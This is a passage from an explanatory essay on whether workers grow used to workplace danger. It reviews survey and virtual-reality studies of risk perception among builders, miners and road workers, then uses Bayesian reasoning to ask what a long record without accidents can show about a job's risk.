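Men over 55, however, had the highest death rate of any age group (10.9) and gave the lowest average rating (3.60), while men aged 25 to 40 had the lowest death rate (6.4) and gave the highest rating (4.39). Assuming older men have had more contact with hazards, this is what we would expect if familiarity lowers the sense of danger. Other explanations are possible, since a fall that injures a young man may kill an older one, and the age groups may do different work. Among the American miners, by contrast, older workers gave higher ratings.

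García-Mainar and Montuenga then held many of these differences constant, including age, education, occupation, industry and the death rate itself. Each year in the job now raised the rating by 0.014 points, or 0.28 points over twenty years. But a man who stays in his job also gets older, and in their model ratings rise with age until about 35 and then fall. For a man who starts a job at 20 and stays, the two effects together raise the predicted rating by about 0.6 points by his late thirties, then lower it by about 0.5 points by age 55, leaving it roughly where it started. This calculation combines the answers of different men, so it may not match any one man's career.

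The ratings reflected large differences in death rates between industries. Construction had more than twice the death rate of services, and construction workers gave an average rating of 5.32, compared with 3.71 in services. Within similar jobs, however, ratings hardly followed the death rate. Doubling it from 8.5 to 17 per 100,000 raised the predicted rating only from 4.19 to 4.25. This may be partly because the researchers spread a small number of deaths over 5,120 categories of worker, so many of the rates must be imprecise, which weakens any correlation. The weak link would also make sense if men judged their jobs by the minor accidents they saw, because few of them would ever have seen a death.

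García-Mainar and Montuenga provide weak evidence that people get used to danger. They report that men whose "workgroup" had a higher death rate perceived less risk, other things being equal. But each workgroup consisted of men of similar age and education, who might work in different industries and never meet. Adding the group's death rate to the model also doubled the estimated effect of higher education, which suggests that the model did not separate the two effects well. In more demanding analyses, the workgroup effect shrank and was no longer significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

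Workers' ratings of their own risk varied more with union membership than with tenure. Union members had a lower death rate than non-members (7.4 against 8.8 per 100,000), yet they rated their risk higher (4.79 against 4.02). With other factors held constant, the gap in ratings was 0.80 points, nearly three times the estimated effect of twenty years in the job. Unions may make members more aware of hazards, or worried men may be more likely to join. If unions do raise awareness, what workers hear about a hazard could easily affect their sense of danger more than years of working with it.

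### How the results compare

The table lists the direction of each result as experience increases.

| Field | Study | Measure of experience | What people judged or did | Direction with more experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction, Spain | Lafuente and colleagues | Years of work | Danger of own tasks | Lower |
| Construction, Italy | Mastrantonio and Cofini | Years of seniority | Whether injuries are a relevant danger | Higher, but not significant after adjustment |
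| Mining, US | Bellanca and colleagues | Years in mining | Overall risk of two pictured hazards | Higher at first, with a dip at 21 to 30 years |
| Mining, US | Bellanca and colleagues | Years at one site | Same two hazards | Severity lower, probability higher, overall risk unchanged |
| Mining, US | Haas and colleagues | Years in current position | Finding hazards in images | Higher up to 20 years, unclear after that |
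| Mining area, China | Zheng and colleagues | Involvement in mining | Risk of mining | Lower |
| All industries, Spain | García-Mainar and Montuenga | Years in current job | Risk of own job | Slightly lower after 15 years, slightly higher with other factors held constant |

If experience strongly and generally lowered danger ratings, most of these rows should show it, and they don't. A weaker effect could still exist. Experience may raise workers' ratings by teaching them about hazards they had overlooked, but also lower their ratings as their fear fades. If these two effects are about equal, a survey will find no change.

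### Other things that change with years of service

Surveys taken at one time also don't separate the effects of contact with a hazard from those of everything else that comes with a long career. Suppose new roofers spend all their time on roofs, veterans spend half of theirs supervising from the ground, and both groups rate the danger of roof work at 8 out of 10 and ground work at 2. The new roofers will rate their jobs at 8 and the veterans at 5, although no one's view of the danger of roof work has changed. A researcher could avoid this by asking everyone about the same task, as Bellanca and colleagues did, but would then miss any change in how workers feel about their own jobs.

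Skill causes a similar problem, since a skilled veteran may be right to rate his own risk lower. A researcher who wants to know whether he also underestimates the roof's danger would have to ask him how dangerous it is for an average worker. Veterans may also be calmer because frightened or injured colleagues have left, or because people who need a job prefer to believe it is safe.

Workers may also hide their fear from one another. A roofer might worry that if he admits he is frightened, his crew will stop trusting him or his foreman will send him home. If he acts calm, the apprentices will think he feels nothing and copy him, and over time the whole crew could look fearless while each member is privately afraid. If veterans conceal fear better than newcomers do, their behaviour and survey answers will make their loss of fear look larger than it is. But newcomers could have more reason to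 conceal fear, since they still have to prove themselves, and a survey would then underestimate the loss.

The setting of a survey may affect how much people hide. Lafuente's team interviewed builders face to face at their construction sites, and the workers in L'Aquila filled in questionnaires on site during the working day. The American miners answered with handheld clickers in a classroom, which probably made it easier to give an unpopular answer. But all three surveys were about danger, and a worker can say that a job is dangerous without admitting that it frightens him, so concealment would probably distort their results less than it would distort answers to a question about fear.

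## Does repeated exposure itself cause the drop?

Researchers can't repeatedly send volunteers onto a real ledge, so several teams have used virtual reality (VR) to follow the same people through repeated exposure to a simulated hazard. Participants usually become less anxious or less watchful, often within twenty minutes, but there is much less evidence that they judge the hazard to be less risky. It is also hard to tell whether their fear faded or whether they learned, correctly, that the simulation would not hurt them.

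### The virtual plank

Haj-Ali and colleagues measured both fear and risk-taking in their plank experiment at University College London. They analysed data from 159 people with an average age of about 22, nearly three quarters of them women. Each person stood on a real plank, 5.5 metres long and 17.5 centimetres wide, on the laboratory floor. The headset showed a matching plank several hundred feet up, so participants felt the real plank under their feet as they walked along the virtual one.

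Each participant completed 15 trials. A trial began in a virtual lift on the ground, where the participant told an experimenter how anxious and how excited they felt, each from 0 to 10. The lift then took them up to the plank, where they had 20 seconds to do whatever they liked, including nothing. The researchers recorded the farthest point they reached. Anyone who stepped off saw themselves fall to the ground, and the researchers counted that as walking the full length. Everyone received £6 however far they walked.

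Only eight people reached the end on their first trial. In later trials people walked further, while their anxiety and excitement both fell. Anxiety fell by about 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) per trial, or about 0.8 between the first trial and the fifteenth. This is a large drop for an experience that probably lasted about 15 minutes. The estimated drop hardly changed when the researchers allowed for how far people walked.

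The rise in distance may be smaller than the researchers' model suggests. Once a person had reached the end, the researchers left out that person's later trials, so the record of anyone who reached the end finishes at the highest possible value. Even someone who walked a random distance each time would tend to show an upward trend under this rule.

Practice at walking on a plank does not explain the rise, since 29 of the 30 people in the ground-level test reached the end on their first attempt. They also reported less anxiety than the people high in the air, averaging 1.5 compared with 3.1. However, balancing may be harder with a drop on both sides, and the ground-level test would not detect improvement at that.

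People whose anxiety fell faster also increased their distance faster, but the link was weak. The standardised coefficient was 0.25 (ignoring the sign), so differences in how fast anxiety fell account for only about 6 per cent of the differences in how fast people increased their distance. For excitement, the figure is about 3 per cent. Neither anxiety at the start nor general anxiety predicted how quickly people took more risk.

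Haj-Ali and colleagues suggest that anxiety normally holds people back, so they take more risk as it fades. They acknowledge that a third factor could explain the correlation, but they think it less likely that walking further reduced anxiety, since a bigger risk should be more frightening. They seem to discount this possibility too quickly. Someone who walks to the end of the plank and returns unharmed has better evidence that it is harmless than someone who stays by the lift door, and so may be calmer next time. Exposure therapy, which the researchers also discuss, reduces patients' fear through repeated contact with what they fear.

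Participants may also have learned from falling. Just under half of them stepped off the plank at least once, and about half of those did so within the first five trials. A person who drops several hundred feet and lands unhurt has good reason to worry less about the next walk. The researchers found the same results when they excluded the trials with falls, but people could still have applied what they learned from a fall to later trials. A better test would be to check when anxiety declined. If it dropped sharply after a person's first fall, learning would be the more likely cause, whereas habituation should produce a steadier decline.

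The researchers did not test for spontaneous recovery or dishabituation, the two signatures of habituation. They could have tested for recovery by inviting people back a week later to see whether their anxiety had partly returned. They also had no group that spent the same time in the headset but went up only on the first and last trials, which would have separated the effect of repeated walks from the effect of getting used to the equipment.

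The main experiment also measured anxiety rather than perceived risk. A separate group of 35 people rated how risky it felt to be at the point they had reached, and they gave higher ratings the further they had walked. The researchers controlled for trial number because they expected repetition to lower the ratings, but they report only the effect of distance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that anxiety falls, but it does not establish that perceived risk does too.

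Several features of the study make its results harder to apply to roofers or miners. The participants came from a university recruitment pool and were probably mostly students, and the researchers advised people with a severe fear of heights not to sign up. Participants knew they were in no real danger, which may have made their fear fade faster. They also reported their feelings aloud to an experimenter, so some may have tried to appear brave. The researchers began recording skin responses, which are harder to fake, but the equipment failed after 53 people. They also did not register their analysis plan in advance.

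Fear also falls with repetition at real heights. *Effects of age and arm movement condition on dynamic balance performance* describes an experiment by Zaback and co-workers in which healthy young adults balanced 24 times, 20 of them in a more threatening position. Their fear of falling decreased significantly over the series. In a virtual height task in the same paper, people were less afraid on the second trial than on the first, but they also felt steadier and found the task easier. They may therefore have become less afraid partly because they felt more in control.

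### Watching for vehicles

Workers on foot at roadworks are sometimes hit by slow-moving vehicles whose alarms are sounding. A team that began its work at Texas A&M University built a simulation to find out whether people stop paying attention to such alarms. Participants sweep debris from a virtual road, using a real broomstick fitted with motion controllers. A street-cleaning vehicle repeatedly approaches them from behind with its alarm on, then turns the alarm off and backs away. On each pass, the researchers record whether the participant looks round and, if so, how far away the vehicle is at that moment. A shorter distance means the participant took longer to look.

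Kim and Ahn (2020), in *Using a Virtual Reality-based Experiment Environment to Examine Risk Habituation*, tried the simulation on three graduate students. All three looked round later as the passes went on. The distance at which they looked shrank by about 10 centimetres per pass for the student who changed least and about 54 centimetres for the student who changed most, who ignored the vehicle completely on 10 of 22 passes. Another student said he stopped hearing the alarm once he felt short of time.

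A larger experiment with 32 students produced a similar decline. Kim, Anderson and Ahn (2021), in *Reducing Risk Habituation to Struck-By Hazards in a Road Construction Environment*, told participants to pay attention to approaching equipment and gave them up to 20 minutes in the simulation. The researchers scaled each person's checking distances (how far away the vehicle was when they looked round) from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest, and on this scale the distance fell by 0.023 per minute. For someone whose checking distances ranged from 8.5 to 18.1 metres, that would be a drop of about 4.4 metres in the typical distance over 20 minutes. This calculation covers only the passes on which people looked round, and four students never did so in the first session.

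The decline was less clear among people who did this work for a living. In *Road Construction Workers' Boredom Susceptibility, Habituation to Warning Alarms, and Accident Proneness*, Kim, Yan and colleagues (2022) analysed 33 employees of an American construction company. Their checking distance also tended to shrink over time, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.075). It shrank faster among workers who scored as easily bored on a personality questionnaire. For each extra point on the ten-point boredom scale, the odds that the virtual vehicle hit the worker were 1.92 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 1.18 to 3.79). The average rate of decline may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly any one worker stops paying attention.

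Workers with more years of experience did not check the vehicle any less often, but this estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence against the idea that a long career dulls attention. Judging by its standard error, ten more years of experience could plausibly go with a checking rate about 40 percentage points higher or lower. Also, more than two thirds of the workers had been in the trade for less than five years.

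The participants' explanations suggest that they were learning about the vehicle and not only losing interest in its alarm. Most students said they had stopped looking because they were concentrating on the sweeping and thought the vehicles were moving normally and posed no threat. The workers gave similar reasons. Their belief was accurate for most of the session, because the researchers had programmed the vehicle to back away at a set distance from the participant (7.5 metres in the workers' version). A participant who noticed this could reasonably ignore the alarm until the vehicle behaved differently.

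To separate learning from fading attention, the researchers could pause the simulation and ask participants how many of the next 100 passes would end in a collision if they never looked round. If their estimates fell along with their checking, they would probably have learned that the vehicle was harmless. If they checked less but their estimates stayed the same, fading attention would be the better explanation. The researchers could also tell some participants that the vehicle occasionally fails to stop. Those who had stopped looking because they thought it was safe should then start again.

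The sweeping task may also have contributed to the decline. Concentrating on one task leaves less attention for anything else, and the researchers chose sweeping partly to speed up the decline. A group that stood on the virtual road with nothing to do would show how much of the decline came from repeated alarms alone. Kim, Yan and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are more likely to ignore repeated or unnecessary alarms and may then miss a real warning. The same problem could affect approval prompts from AI agents.

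### What a simulated accident changes

The researchers also tested whether an accident would make people watchful again. In the student experiment, once a participant had failed more than 11 times to check the vehicle, it drove at them. Unless they moved out of the way, they saw the collision from their own point of view, heard it and felt the controllers vibrate. About 15 minutes into the session, a passing truck could also hit them. Everyone returned a week later for a second session.

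| Result of first session | Students | Passes checked in first session | Passes checked a week later | Had an accident in second session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 24 | 38% | 70% | 10 |
| No accident | 8 | 71% | 78% | 6 |

The students who had an accident checked far more often a week later, while the small increase among the others was not statistically significant. The accident also seems to have slowed the loss of vigilance in the second session. Checking distance still shrank over time among students who had had an accident, but more slowly than among those who had not (p = 0.048).

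However, the simulation mostly gave accidents to the people who checked least, rather than to people chosen at random. Some of them may just have been unusually inattentive that day, and would have checked more often the following week anyway. The students without an accident also had less room to improve. To measure the effect of the accident, the researchers would need to let some inattentive participants finish the session unharmed, then compare them a week later with inattentive participants who had an accident.

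In *Virtual accident curb risk habituation in workers by restoring sensory responses*, Kim, Grégoire and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with 31 road workers. Twenty had a virtual accident in the first session, and a week later their checking rate was about 62 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 50 to 74). The rate hardly changed among the other 11. An increase this large is unlikely to be only a return to normal after a bad day. But the sample closely resembles that of the boredom study, in which 21 of 33 workers had an accident, so the two papers may largely describe the same people.

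The increase could still come from learning, as Kim, Grégoire and colleagues acknowledge. Before the accident, participants had only seen the vehicle stop. Afterwards they knew it could hit them, so they had reason to watch it. An effect that lasts a week also looks more like learning than like the temporary arousal of dishabituation. These two experiments didn't test anyone after a longer gap, so they can't show whether the effect would last a month or a year.

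The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, to measure workers' brain responses to an alarm and a matched control sound before the first VR session and after the second. The analysis included 19 workers, 16 of whom had experienced an accident. Before the first session, their brain response between 540 and 660 milliseconds after the sound began was weaker for the alarm than for the control sound, as we would expect if hearing alarms at work had dulled their response. After the second session, the two responses no longer differed significantly, and the change in the gap between them was significant (p = 0.036).

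This result is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The researchers expected a change in the early, automatic response to the alarm to have the most lasting effect on behaviour, but the difference between responses to the alarm and the control sound did not change significantly in the earliest period they analysed, from 220 to 420 milliseconds. No group of workers heard the sounds twice without the VR training in between, so hearing them again might itself have changed the response. The second recording also came after another VR session, so it does not show that one accident affected the brain response for a full week. The initial difference in responses could also have come from the sounds themselves.

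Comparing workers with people who have not spent years around alarms would help with the last problem. Texas A&M University's *Can virtual reality and AI help construction workers avoid accidents?* (2026) describes a later EEG study that made this comparison. Construction workers still detected the alarms at a basic sensory level, but their brains appeared to devote less attention to them as warnings. The researchers also found that workers on active highway sites spent more time looking towards approaching traffic after virtual training. The article gives no figures for either study and does not mention a comparison group for the highway test. Workers in that test may have looked up more often because researchers were watching them.

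### Ratings of danger over several weeks

Few experiments have measured perceived risk itself over repeated exposures. Umair, Seo and Koo (2024), in *Impact of Repeated Virtual Reality Safety training*, did so with 45 PhD students in Hong Kong. The students crossed virtual scaffolding on a tall building and had to put on a helmet and harness, look for gaps in the scaffolding and identify corroded platforms. Those who broke the safety rules could fall or be hit by a falling object. The students answered a questionnaire about risk before the training and after each of three weekly sessions.

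The participants' average score rose from 5.18 before the training to 5.70 after the first session, then fell to 5.22 after the second and 4.97 after the third. The initial rise was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), while the fall between the first and third sessions was clearer (p = 0.002). The final score did not differ significantly from the score before the training.

Umair and colleagues conclude that repeating the training makes people habituate to the danger. The pattern fits a dishabituating stimulus that loses its effect with repetition, if the first simulated accident raised the students' sense of danger and later ones raised it less. But the students may also have learned to fasten the harness and avoid the accidents, so a lower rating could reflect better control. No comparison group answered the questionnaire four times without the training, so some of the change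 could have come from repeating the questions.

The experiment also differs from ordinary working life because the students repeatedly experienced accidents or the threat of them, whereas a roofer mostly experiences days on which nothing goes wrong. The drop in the students' ratings is therefore evidence that accident training can lose its effect, but it is of little use for judging whether a long run of safe days lowers perceived risk.

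### Other explanations for calm veterans

Even if repetition reduces fear in the laboratory, it may not be the main reason some experienced workers are calm. They might, for example, be the ones who never worried much. Suppose 100 people start work as roofers. Half rate the danger at 8 out of 10 and half at 4, so the average is 6. After five years, 40 of the worried roofers and 10 of the calm ones have left. The average among the remaining 50 is now 4.8, although no one's rating has changed.

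This selective departure can't explain the results of the VR experiments, which measured changes in the same people over a short time. Researchers surveying workers could easily detect it if they had asked everyone to rate the danger in their first week. They could then check whether the people who left had given higher ratings than those who stayed, and whether the ratings of those who stayed had fallen. If departure were the whole explanation, the veterans' ratings would not have changed.

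Workers leaving the job could also hide a real loss of fear. Reckless workers may be more likely to be injured or lose their jobs, which would leave the more cautious ones behind. If those who stayed had become calmer over the years, a comparison of newcomers and veterans might show no difference.

Workers may also believe a job is safe because they would rather not think of it as dangerous. A miner with a mortgage in a mining town can't easily change jobs, and it would be unpleasant to go underground every morning thinking he might die there. He could avoid that by deciding that the mine is safe, or that accidents only happen to careless people. He might decide this before his first shift, so repeated exposure isn't necessary.

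Timing could help distinguish a belief adopted for comfort from habituation. Such a belief could appear as soon as someone accepts the job, and a holiday would give him no reason to drop it. Habituation should develop with exposure and partly reverse after a break. Researchers could also compare miners with government inspectors who spend as much time underground but can easily move to other work. If the miners rate the same tunnels as safer, something other than exposure must be involved, though it could be that the miners know the tunnels better.

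A new safeguard could provide another test. Suppose a mine introduces a reliable system that warns of rockfalls, and researchers ask the miners how dangerous the work was without it. Miners who had been avoiding the thought of danger might now find it easier to admit that the old conditions were dangerous. Habituation alone gives no reason to expect their ratings of those conditions to rise. But managers may also explain why the mine needed the system, which could itself raise the ratings, so the researchers would have to compare these miners with others who had heard the same explanation but not yet received the system.

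Safeguards can also make people bolder without repeated exposure. Kim and Ahn describe a simulated roofing experiment by Hasanzadeh and co-workers in which roofers with more protection took more risks. If veterans trust their harnesses more than newcomers do, they may take more risks even if they are just as aware of how dangerous a fall would be. Researchers could test this by asking both groups about the same roof with and without a harness. Veterans who trust the equipment should differ from newcomers mainly when the question includes the harness, while those whose fear of heights has faded should be calmer than newcomers in both cases.

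## When is a long safe record good evidence that a job is safe?

A worker who grows calmer over the years may have learned that his job is safer than he first thought. If he began with an exaggerated fear, every safe day gives him a reason to lower it, and doing so makes his judgement more accurate. If he still felt the same fear after ten years without an accident, he would be ignoring good evidence.

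There is some reason to expect newcomers to overestimate a job's danger at first. The economist Viscusi (1996) shows in *Individual Rationality, Hazard Warnings, and the Foundations of Tort Law* that people tend to overestimate deaths from rare causes, such as botulism and tornadoes, and underestimate deaths from common ones, such as heart disease. A newcomer who overestimates the risk of a rare workplace accident in the same way could lower their estimate without underestimating the danger. But these were estimates of deaths in a whole population, and people may judge their own jobs differently. The Spanish men in their first year in a job, for instance, rated their risk no higher than men with up to 15 years' service, although their death rate was much higher. Viscusi also makes an exception for hidden hazards. He doubts that shipyard workers in the Second World War understood how dangerous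 their exposure to asbestos was, so they probably underestimated the risk from the start.

### What a safe record can rule out

Suppose a worker at a chemical plant opens a valve 20 times a day, or 5,000 times in a year of 250 working days, and nothing goes wrong. Let p be the chance that one opening causes an explosion, so the chance of a safe opening is 1 − p. If p is the same every time and one opening has no effect on the next, the chance of two safe openings in a row is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance of n in a row is (1 − p)^n.

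If the risk were 1 in 1,000, the worker would have only a 0.7 per cent chance of getting through 5,000 openings safely. At 1 in 100,000 his chance would be 95.1 per cent. His safe year is about 140 times as likely under the lower risk, so if he had been undecided between the two, he should now strongly favour it. But at 1 in 1,000,000 his chance would be 99.5 per cent, so he has learned almost nothing about whether the risk is 1 in 100,000 or ten times smaller. He would need about 333,000 safe openings, or 67 years of work, for a clean record to favour the smaller risk by 20 to 1.

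Statisticians often summarise a clean record by its 95 per cent upper bound, the risk at which a safe run that long would happen only 5 per cent of the time. For n jobs, each with risk p, they solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is roughly 3/n. After 5,000 safe openings, it is about 1 in 1,700. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a later reminder, argues that every surgeon should know the rule because a run of operations without complications does not prove that a technique is safe.

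The bound is a worst case, and the true risk may be far lower. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate, chosen to keep the largest expected error small. For the valve this gives 1 in 12,500. They apply the formula to a hospital that changed its treatment of sepsis and then treated 50 patients without a preventable death. The national rate of preventable deaths was 1 in 100 cases. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 per cent, while their formula gives 0.8 per cent, which they take as a sign that the risk has fallen. This reading is generous, because even at a rate of 1 in 100 a hospital would have about a 60 per cent chance of treating 50 patients without a preventable death. A worker who concludes from a short safe run that his site is safer than average makes the same mistake.

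### The estimate a worker starts with

What a worker should now believe also depends on what he believed before. Bayesian statisticians describe that starting belief with a probability distribution called a prior. A convenient choice for a risk is the Beta(a, b) distribution, which treats the belief as if it came from an earlier record of a accidents in a + b exposures. The starting estimate of the risk is a/(a + b). Each safe exposure adds one to the total number of exposures, so after n safe exposures the estimate falls to a/(a + b + n).

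A Beta(1, 99) prior can represent a frightened newcomer who thinks 1 opening in 100 will cause an explosion. If he makes 100 safe openings a week, his estimate should fall to 1 in 200 after the first week, 1 in 1,100 after ten weeks, and 1 in 5,100 after a working year of 50 weeks. The estimate halves in the first week and then falls more slowly each week. Fear that fades through habituation could follow a similar curve, so a steep early drop does not show that a worker has stopped thinking about the evidence.

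Workers can also begin with the same estimate and end with very different ones. Someone with a Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior also starts at 1 in 100, but holds the belief less firmly and should reach about 1 in 50,000 after the same year. Someone with a Beta(50, 4,950) prior holds it more firmly and should only come down to 1 in 200. All three have followed the rule correctly, so it is hard to tell from a veteran's low danger rating alone that he is biased.

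After many safe exposures (large n), the estimate is close to a/n, so a worker who started with ten times the a will still have an estimate about ten times as high until somebody has an accident. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that even the priors statisticians use to represent ignorance give very different answers after a clean record, and they recommend thinking hard about what is already known.

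Their example is a new contrast agent, a substance that doctors give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients reacted to the new one. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could still be as high as 1.8 per cent, twelve times the old agent's. Winkler and colleagues instead start with an estimate of 0.15 per cent, the old agent's risk, and a 95 per cent chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75 per cent. After the 167 patients, their estimate falls to 0.022 per cent. This fall is surprisingly large, since even at the old rate a run of 167 patients without a reaction would happen 78 per cent of the time. It occurs because their starting assumptions included a small chance of a much higher risk, which accounted for much of the original estimate, and the run without reactions made that chance far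 smaller.

A worker can also start with an estimate of zero. Viscusi writes in *Risk Perceptions in Regulation, Tort Liability, and the Market* that people who have never heard of a hazard generally act as if its probability were zero. In the formula, a is then 0, and the estimate stays at 0 however many safe exposures follow. Such a worker is calm from his first day because he doesn't know about the hazard, so his safe record doesn't explain his calm.

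Using the upper bound as a cautious estimate can backfire. Winkler and colleagues describe a screening programme for genetic disorders that had tested about 13,000 newborns, all correctly negative, when co-author Smith's daughter became the first to test positive. They get a 1.8 per cent chance that she had the disorder if they take the upper bound, 3/13,000, as the false-positive rate, and 5.3 per cent if they use a Beta(1, 999) prior, which gives a rate of 1 in 14,000. A plant worker faces a similar question when a gas alarm that has never given a false warning sounds. If he assumes a high rate of false alarms to be cautious, he will underestimate the chance that the gas is real.

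### When the accident would be very costly

Several levels of risk can be consistent with the same safe record. The differences between them matter little if the accident would be minor, but a great deal if it would be a disaster. Suppose an explosion at the plant would cost $1 billion, and before the year of 5,000 safe openings a manager thinks four values of the risk are equally likely. The table shows how likely she should think each value is after that year.

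| Risk per opening | Chance of 5,000 safe openings | Belief before | Belief after | Expected loss per opening at this risk | Share of overall expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 25% | 0.3% | $1,000,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 60.7% | 25% | 23.7% | $100,000 | 78% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95.1% | 25% | 37.2% | $10,000 | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.5% | 25% | 38.9% | $1,000 | 1% |

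The safe year should make the manager much calmer. Her average estimate of the risk falls from about 1 in 3,600 to 1 in 33,000, and she can almost rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000. But the expected loss is still about $30,000 each time someone opens the valve, and 91 per cent of it comes from the three risks that the safe year has not ruled out. She now thinks the risk is probably 1 in 100,000 or less, but most of the expected loss comes from the 24 per cent chance that it is 1 in 10,000.

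Suppose a safeguard that prevents explosions would cost $20 million a year. It is worth buying if the risk is 1 in 100,000, because the expected loss from another 5,000 openings is then $50 million, but not if the risk is 1 in 1,000,000, because the expected loss is then $5 million. The safe year barely helps her judge which of these risks is correct. If the accident were a $1,000 injury instead, the expected loss would be at most $5,000 a year under any of the four risks, so she could reject the safeguard without knowing which was correct.

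### Evidence that workers learn

Workers seem to know a good deal about the accidents that happen often. In a study of 496 workers described in Viscusi's *Job Safety*, the share who called their jobs dangerous rose with their industry's injury rate. It was 24 per cent in industries with five or fewer disabling injuries per million hours worked, such as the manufacture of women's outerwear, and 100 per cent in those with forty or more, such as logging. A crew of 50 people working 2,000 hours a year each would see about four disabling injuries a year at the higher rate and one every two years at the lower, so workers could easily have learned how dangerous their jobs were from the injuries around them. But loggers may also have known that logging was dangerous before they started the job.

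Viscusi also found that workers' estimates of their accident risk at four large chemical plants matched the published rate. This is impressive if they worked it out for themselves, though the group could match the rate without each worker being accurate. Most of the accidents counted in a published rate are ordinary injuries, so the match is not evidence that the workers could judge the risk of an explosion.

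Viscusi and O'Conner (1984), in *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, monitored how chemical workers responded to alternative labels on chemicals to see whether they revised their beliefs as Bayesian statistics would require. Viscusi later described research at four chemical plants, apparently this experiment, and reported that hazard warnings could change both the workers' sense of risk and their willingness to do the job. The amount of new information in a warning mattered more than the level of risk it described. A worker who already knows that a chemical burns skin learns little from another label with the same warning. The experiment supports the idea that workers revise their beliefs sensibly when given new information, but it did not test what they conclude from months in which nothing happens.

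*Hazard Pay in Unsafe Jobs* summarises a learning model that Viscusi published in 1979, in which people take jobs knowing little about the hazards and learn more once they start. Those who find the job more dangerous than they expected are more likely to leave. Viscusi estimates that about a third of resignations in manufacturing happen because workers discover hazards that they do not think the pay makes up for. But dangerous jobs may also be dirty, tiring or badly run, so some of these people might have left anyway.

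*Worker Learning and Compensating Differentials* (Viscusi and Moore, 1991) describes a worker choosing between a safe job and a risky one over two periods. If he takes the risky job, he lowers his estimate of the danger if he gets through the first period unhurt and raises it if he is injured. He may also learn from injuries to other workers. It can make sense for him to try the risky job because he can leave if it turns out to be more dangerous than he thought, and he should stay if the first period goes well.

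Viscusi and Moore's model predicts that experienced workers who are about to resign will see more danger than new recruits, since many of them have had or seen an accident. They should therefore give up more pay for better injury compensation. Viscusi and Moore report that the resignations of 857 American heads of household from 1981 to 1983 fit this pattern. The result is indirect, because they used industry death rates in place of a direct measure of perceived risk. Still, it is evidence that experience can raise the sense of danger as well as lower it, which fading fear alone cannot easily explain.

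Trying a job and leaving if it proves dangerous protects a worker only if he survives the first warning and gets it early enough to act on. A packer who cuts his hand in the first month can still look for other work, but an operator's first warning may be an explosion that kills him.

Other studies suggest that workers misjudge even the risks they meet every day. Seabury, Reville and colleagues (2005), in *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?*, acknowledge that some workers judge risk fairly accurately, but cite two studies by Zimolong that found systematic errors. Construction workers overestimated the risk of tasks they rarely did or did not fully understand and underestimated the risk of routine ones. Railway shunters, who couple and uncouple train carriages, overestimated the risk of tasks with a dangerous reputation and also underestimated that of routine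 work. These results count against the view that perceived risk falls because workers learn accurately, since routine tasks give them the most evidence. They also count against the simple explanation that workers forget about disasters, as does a survey of 915 workers on Norwegian oil platforms, cited in the same paper, who associated risk more often with disasters and major accidents than with their ordinary tasks. How people treat rare events when they learn from experience is a separate question from what a safe record justifies.

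### When experience teaches well

In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019), Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, applies to safety the distinction between "kind" and "wicked" learning environments from a 2015 paper by Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) explains Hogarth's terms: people in a kind environment get accurate and reliable feedback, while in a wicked one the feedback is missing or biased. One of Hogarth's examples of a kind environment is a meteorologist's, since a meteorologist can compare tomorrow's forecast with tomorrow's weather. A worker who judges how slippery a floor is learns in a similar way.

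Workers can lack feedback about a hazard because accidents are rare or because the harm takes years to appear. If a worker breathes asbestos dust on 250 days and feels well at the end of the year, that is not evidence that the 250 exposures were safe, since any disease would not show for decades. Workers can learn about the danger of cotton dust more easily from experience. Viscusi points out that byssinosis, the lung disease it causes, develops in stages, so early symptoms can warn a worker before the worst harm occurs.

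The formula (1 − p)^n also assumes that the exposures are independent. Suppose the valve at the chemical plant leads to a tank with a relief valve that should open when the pressure surges. The worker opens his own valve 5,000 times a year, but the pressure surges only twice. The relief valve has therefore been tested only twice, though he may feel that he has seen it work all year. The rule of three is unreliable for so few tests, but solving (1 − p)² = 0.05 directly gives an upper bound of 78 per cent on the relief valve's failure rate. A relief valve that fails in three surges out of four would still pass both tests about 6 per cent of the time.

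The hazard must also stay the same. Suppose the risk of an explosion is 1 in 1,000,000 per opening for ten years, and then corrosion raises it to 1 in 1,000. The worker has opened the valve safely 50,000 times, which puts the upper bound on the risk at about 1 in 17,000, so he has good reason to feel safe. Yet at 20 openings a day, he can now expect an explosion within about 50 working days. An engineer whose company replaces its AI model every few months has a similar problem, because part of the safe record comes from models no longer in use.

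### Pooling records

An industry can quickly measure a risk that is too small for any one worker to measure in a lifetime. If 1,000 workers each open similar valves 5,000 times a year, they produce five million exposures. They should expect 50 explosions a year if the risk is 1 in 100,000 per opening and five if it is 1 in 1,000,000, a difference that is easy to detect. A year with no explosions would put the upper bound on the risk at about 1 in 1.7 million.

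A day without an explosion at a storage tank should count as one safe day, even if 200 people work beside the tank. If 1,000 plants each operate 250 days a year, they take four years to build up a million plant-days. The expected number of explosions over that time is one if the daily risk per plant is one in a million, and ten if it is one in 100,000.

Viscusi and Moore got more than 400 death rates by state and industry from a national census of deaths at work that NIOSH compiled for 1981 to 1985. Narrower categories describe each job better but contain fewer deaths, so chance affects their rates more.

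Informally pooled experience, such as that of a worker's own crew, can be misleading because injured people leave. Suppose 1,000 people start work at a plant, 100 are badly hurt and resign, and 900 remain. Everyone still at the plant could truthfully report a clean record, although one in ten of those who started was badly hurt. The plant can calculate the true injury rate only if it keeps the records of those who left.

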